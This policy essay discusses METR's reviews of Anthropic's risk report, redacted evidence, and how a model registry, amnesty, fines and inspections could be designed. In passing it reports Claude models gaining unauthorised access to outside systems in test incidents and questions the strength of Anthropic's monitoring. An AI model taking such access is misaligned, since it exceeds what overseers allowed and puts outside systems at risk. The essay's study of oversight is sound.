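In the autumn of 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claims about risk with two levels of access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

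They could learn this from the fuller document without visiting the company. Even a careful reader of only the public version would probably have overrated the monitoring. A regulator should therefore receive the unredacted report routinely, which would take almost no effort.

Another METR team had much more access. The equivalent of 2.5 full-time team members spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, ending on October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on training compute, staffing and AI use. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

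The public version of the report also conveyed less uncertainty than the private one. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. The public statement was defensible, but it left out uncertainty that would matter to officials deciding how soon to inspect.

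Anthropic told METR it had redacted information that could help other developers move faster. It is reasonable to keep such information from competitors, but not from a regulator that can keep secrets. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. Government inspectors should have the same right. Otherwise, the public can't tell whether a published summary is short because the evidence is thin or because it is secret.

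All this access depended on the company's consent. Anthropic could have vetoed the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, though it made no redactions. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), in October it began giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team, and Anthropic had no veto over their published risk analysis. Google, Meta and OpenAI had also taken part in an earlier pilot, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies can evidently admit outsiders, but only a law could stop them from withdrawing access after a harsh review.

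### A model that crossed the threshold months ago

Suppose a company must register any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. In February it uses 8 × 10^24 to train a coding model for its own staff. In April another team adds 3 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25. The company keeps using the model without registering it. In October an engineer adding up computing bills notices the total.

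All four kinds of laboratory failure could lead to this discovery, and they call for different responses.

| Kind of failure | What happened at the company | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Not reported | Managers knew the total in April and kept quiet | Full penalty |
| Wrongly classified | Staff thought reinforcement learning didn't count | No penalty for a prompt correction; clearer guidance for everyone |
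| Lost from inventory | The second team broke up and nobody kept its records | No penalty for a first mistake, but a search for other forgotten models |
| Never registered | The company had never checked whether the law applied to it | Reduced penalty if it comes forward before officials find it |

Something similar has happened with incidents. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems in three tests. It had found these incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what its models did. In August, while assembling material for METR, the company found transcripts that the scan had missed, including one showing a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or worse severity.

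The company was right to disclose the first three incidents before it was sure that it had found them all. It also seems to have found the fourth largely because somebody outside was about to look. A rule on late discovery should encourage both, and could require the developer to:

- notify officials within 72 hours of realising that a model probably qualifies, even if it doesn't yet know the exact total
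- file a full entry within 30 days, including when the model crossed the threshold, who has used it and for what, where copies are, and any incidents since
- search for other models affected by the same mistake and describe how it searched
- keep the model and its logs until officials agree that it can delete them
- not release the model more widely until it has filed the full entry

The duty to keep the model matters because models are easy to delete. CDC can count only the forgotten vials that laboratories report, so it misses any that people quietly destroy. Officials can also use the logs to form their own view of what happened. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin says Anthropic wrote to Congress that its incidents came from a misconfiguration and were not evidence of misaligned goals, then backed away from the letter. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Calvin's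 criticism and reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed the company could have handled the matter better.

### How generous an amnesty should be

A company that discovers it failed to register a model has to decide whether to report it. Suppose the full penalty is $10 million and the company thinks it has a 10% chance of being caught. Staying silent then costs $1 million on average, so a company that cares only about money will report only if reporting costs less. Halving the penalty for companies that come forward would not be nearly enough, since they would still pay $5 million. If better inspection raised the chance of being caught to 40%, the company would have reason to report even at a cost of up to $4 million. Stronger inspection therefore lets a regulator charge more for late reports without discouraging them.

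A full amnesty would give companies little reason to keep track of their models, because they could correct any mistake without penalty. One solution is to require every large developer to compare its models with its registry entries once a year, and to fine those that skip the comparison. The amnesty would then cover mistakes that a developer made despite checking. It should not cover false statements, repeated failures or harm that a model caused.

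The amnesty also needs a cut-off, preferably when officials first ask about the particular model. If it ended when they announced an inspection, companies would lose their reason to report whatever they found while preparing for it, which is how Anthropic found its fourth incident. The later cut-off would let some companies put off looking until an inspection was due, but the annual comparison would limit the delay.

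### Fines and suspensions

Mitch and colleagues would first give a company a corrective plan, with 30 days to fix critical failures and 90 days to fix moderate ones, and fine it if it did not. They suggest fines of $100,000 to $500,000 for lapses such as late incident reports, up to $10 million for repeated failure to put core protections in place, and at least $10 million for systemic failures, plus perhaps $5 million a day until the company fixes them. Their smallest fine would exceed what New York could charge a company for three months without a disclosure statement.

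They would also cap a company's total fines at a share of its annual revenue, such as 2%. A company with $500 million in revenue would reach its $10 million cap with the first fine for a systemic failure, so the daily penalty would add nothing. The cap sensibly protects small companies, but it means fines alone can't end a serious violation that a company finds profitable.

The RAND scheme would let officials halt the training or deployment of a frontier model until the company fixed critical problems. A narrower power would make more sense in a registry that sets no safety standards. Officials could suspend a model if its developer had knowingly filed false information, refused an inspection or ignored repeated demands to register. They could begin by blocking wider release, and a court could review any order within days.

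Leaving suspension out of a registry law would not protect developers from it, because the government restricted Anthropic's models in June without needing such a law. Developers would probably be better off with a suspension power that has stated grounds and a quick appeal. Companies may still prefer a registry with no suspension power. Calvin also criticised a draft federal bill from Anthropic for seeming to set an "enormously high bar" for the government to block an AI system.

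### Inspecting ten companies instead of 230 laboratories

METR's work at Anthropic took roughly 28 person-weeks (2.5 people for 11 weeks). Reviewing ten large developers twice a year at that scale would take about 12 full-time inspectors. Even at $500,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $6 million a year, less than a quarter of what CDC and APHIS spent on the select agent programme in 2016. The pathogen agencies had about one inspector position for every four or five laboratories, whereas the AI regulator would have more than one for each company. Close scrutiny looks affordable, although the real cost would be higher because METR was studying a single question and Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

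Having so few registrants also makes it harder to suspend one. If officials suspend one laboratory out of 230, most research continues, but suspending a leading AI developer could disrupt millions of users, who may include the government itself. Britain's environment department was in a similar position at Pirbright, where it kept licensing a laboratory whose research it needed.

Anonymous statistics also work less well. Mitch and colleagues would have the regulator publish yearly totals without naming companies. With ten companies, readers could often guess which one had broken the rules, and the regulator might respond by publishing less. It would be simpler to give companies that break the rules a chance to fix the problem, then name them while keeping technical details secret.

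The regulator would also depend heavily on the industry for expertise. Since working on the Carnegie report by Singer and colleagues, one co-author has joined the California office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. People who make such moves bring useful knowledge to government, but an inspector who hopes to work for a company may hesitate to criticise it. Competitive pay, a waiting period before inspectors can join a company they inspected, and an independent budget for computing would help.

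The regulator's place in government also matters. GAO found a conflict of interest in the select agent programme because its parent agencies own some of the laboratories it regulates. RAND's scheme could create a similar conflict by placing the AI regulator in the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business. The regulator would be under a five-member board that the president appoints and the Senate confirms. A separate agency would have less of a conflict, if Congress gave it permanent legal authority and enough money.

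### What critics of audits say

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to check it, and has no authority that the company can't take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to decline the audit. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place in banks, but METR lacks the legal powers those supervisors have.

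Gyges is right about authority, which is a good reason to give inspectors legal powers and have the regulator choose and pay them. Gyges is less convincing in claiming that METR is too close to the company to be useful. METR later called Anthropic's August report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and published the criticism, which the company could have vetoed. But in such a small field, social ties would remain even if inspectors worked for the government, so inspectors should also have to declare those ties and stay out of cases involving close friends.

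Other critics say that audits teach companies to tick boxes. A security expert told the RAND team that companies under rigid rules may assume they are secure once they complete every required step. Select agent inspectors had a similar problem with counting vials. An AI inspector could partly avoid this problem by choosing a few models at random and tracing each from the computing bill to its registry entry, rather than checking that the company has a written policy for doing so.

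### Protecting small and academic developers

Inspection rules written for large companies can easily burden other organizations. Under the RAND tiers, a university that trained a model the size of GPT-3 would face yearly audits, and even the smallest general-purpose models would need a registry entry. Small defence contractors report that security rules keep them out of government work, and some select agent researchers have left their field partly because of paperwork.

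A threshold of 10^25 operations would exempt most academic projects. The few that crossed it could file a short form without a fee, and their compute provider could supply the main figure. Officials would visit only if they had evidence of a dangerous capability or a false entry. The government gives small defence contractors free advice and training, and a registry could do the same. Fines for a university should depend on the project's budget, since 2% of a large university's revenue could be far more than the project cost.

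These concessions would give a large company a reason to move a sensitive project to a small subsidiary or a friendly university. The registry should therefore count affiliated companies together and treat a project as belonging to whoever pays for most of its computing.
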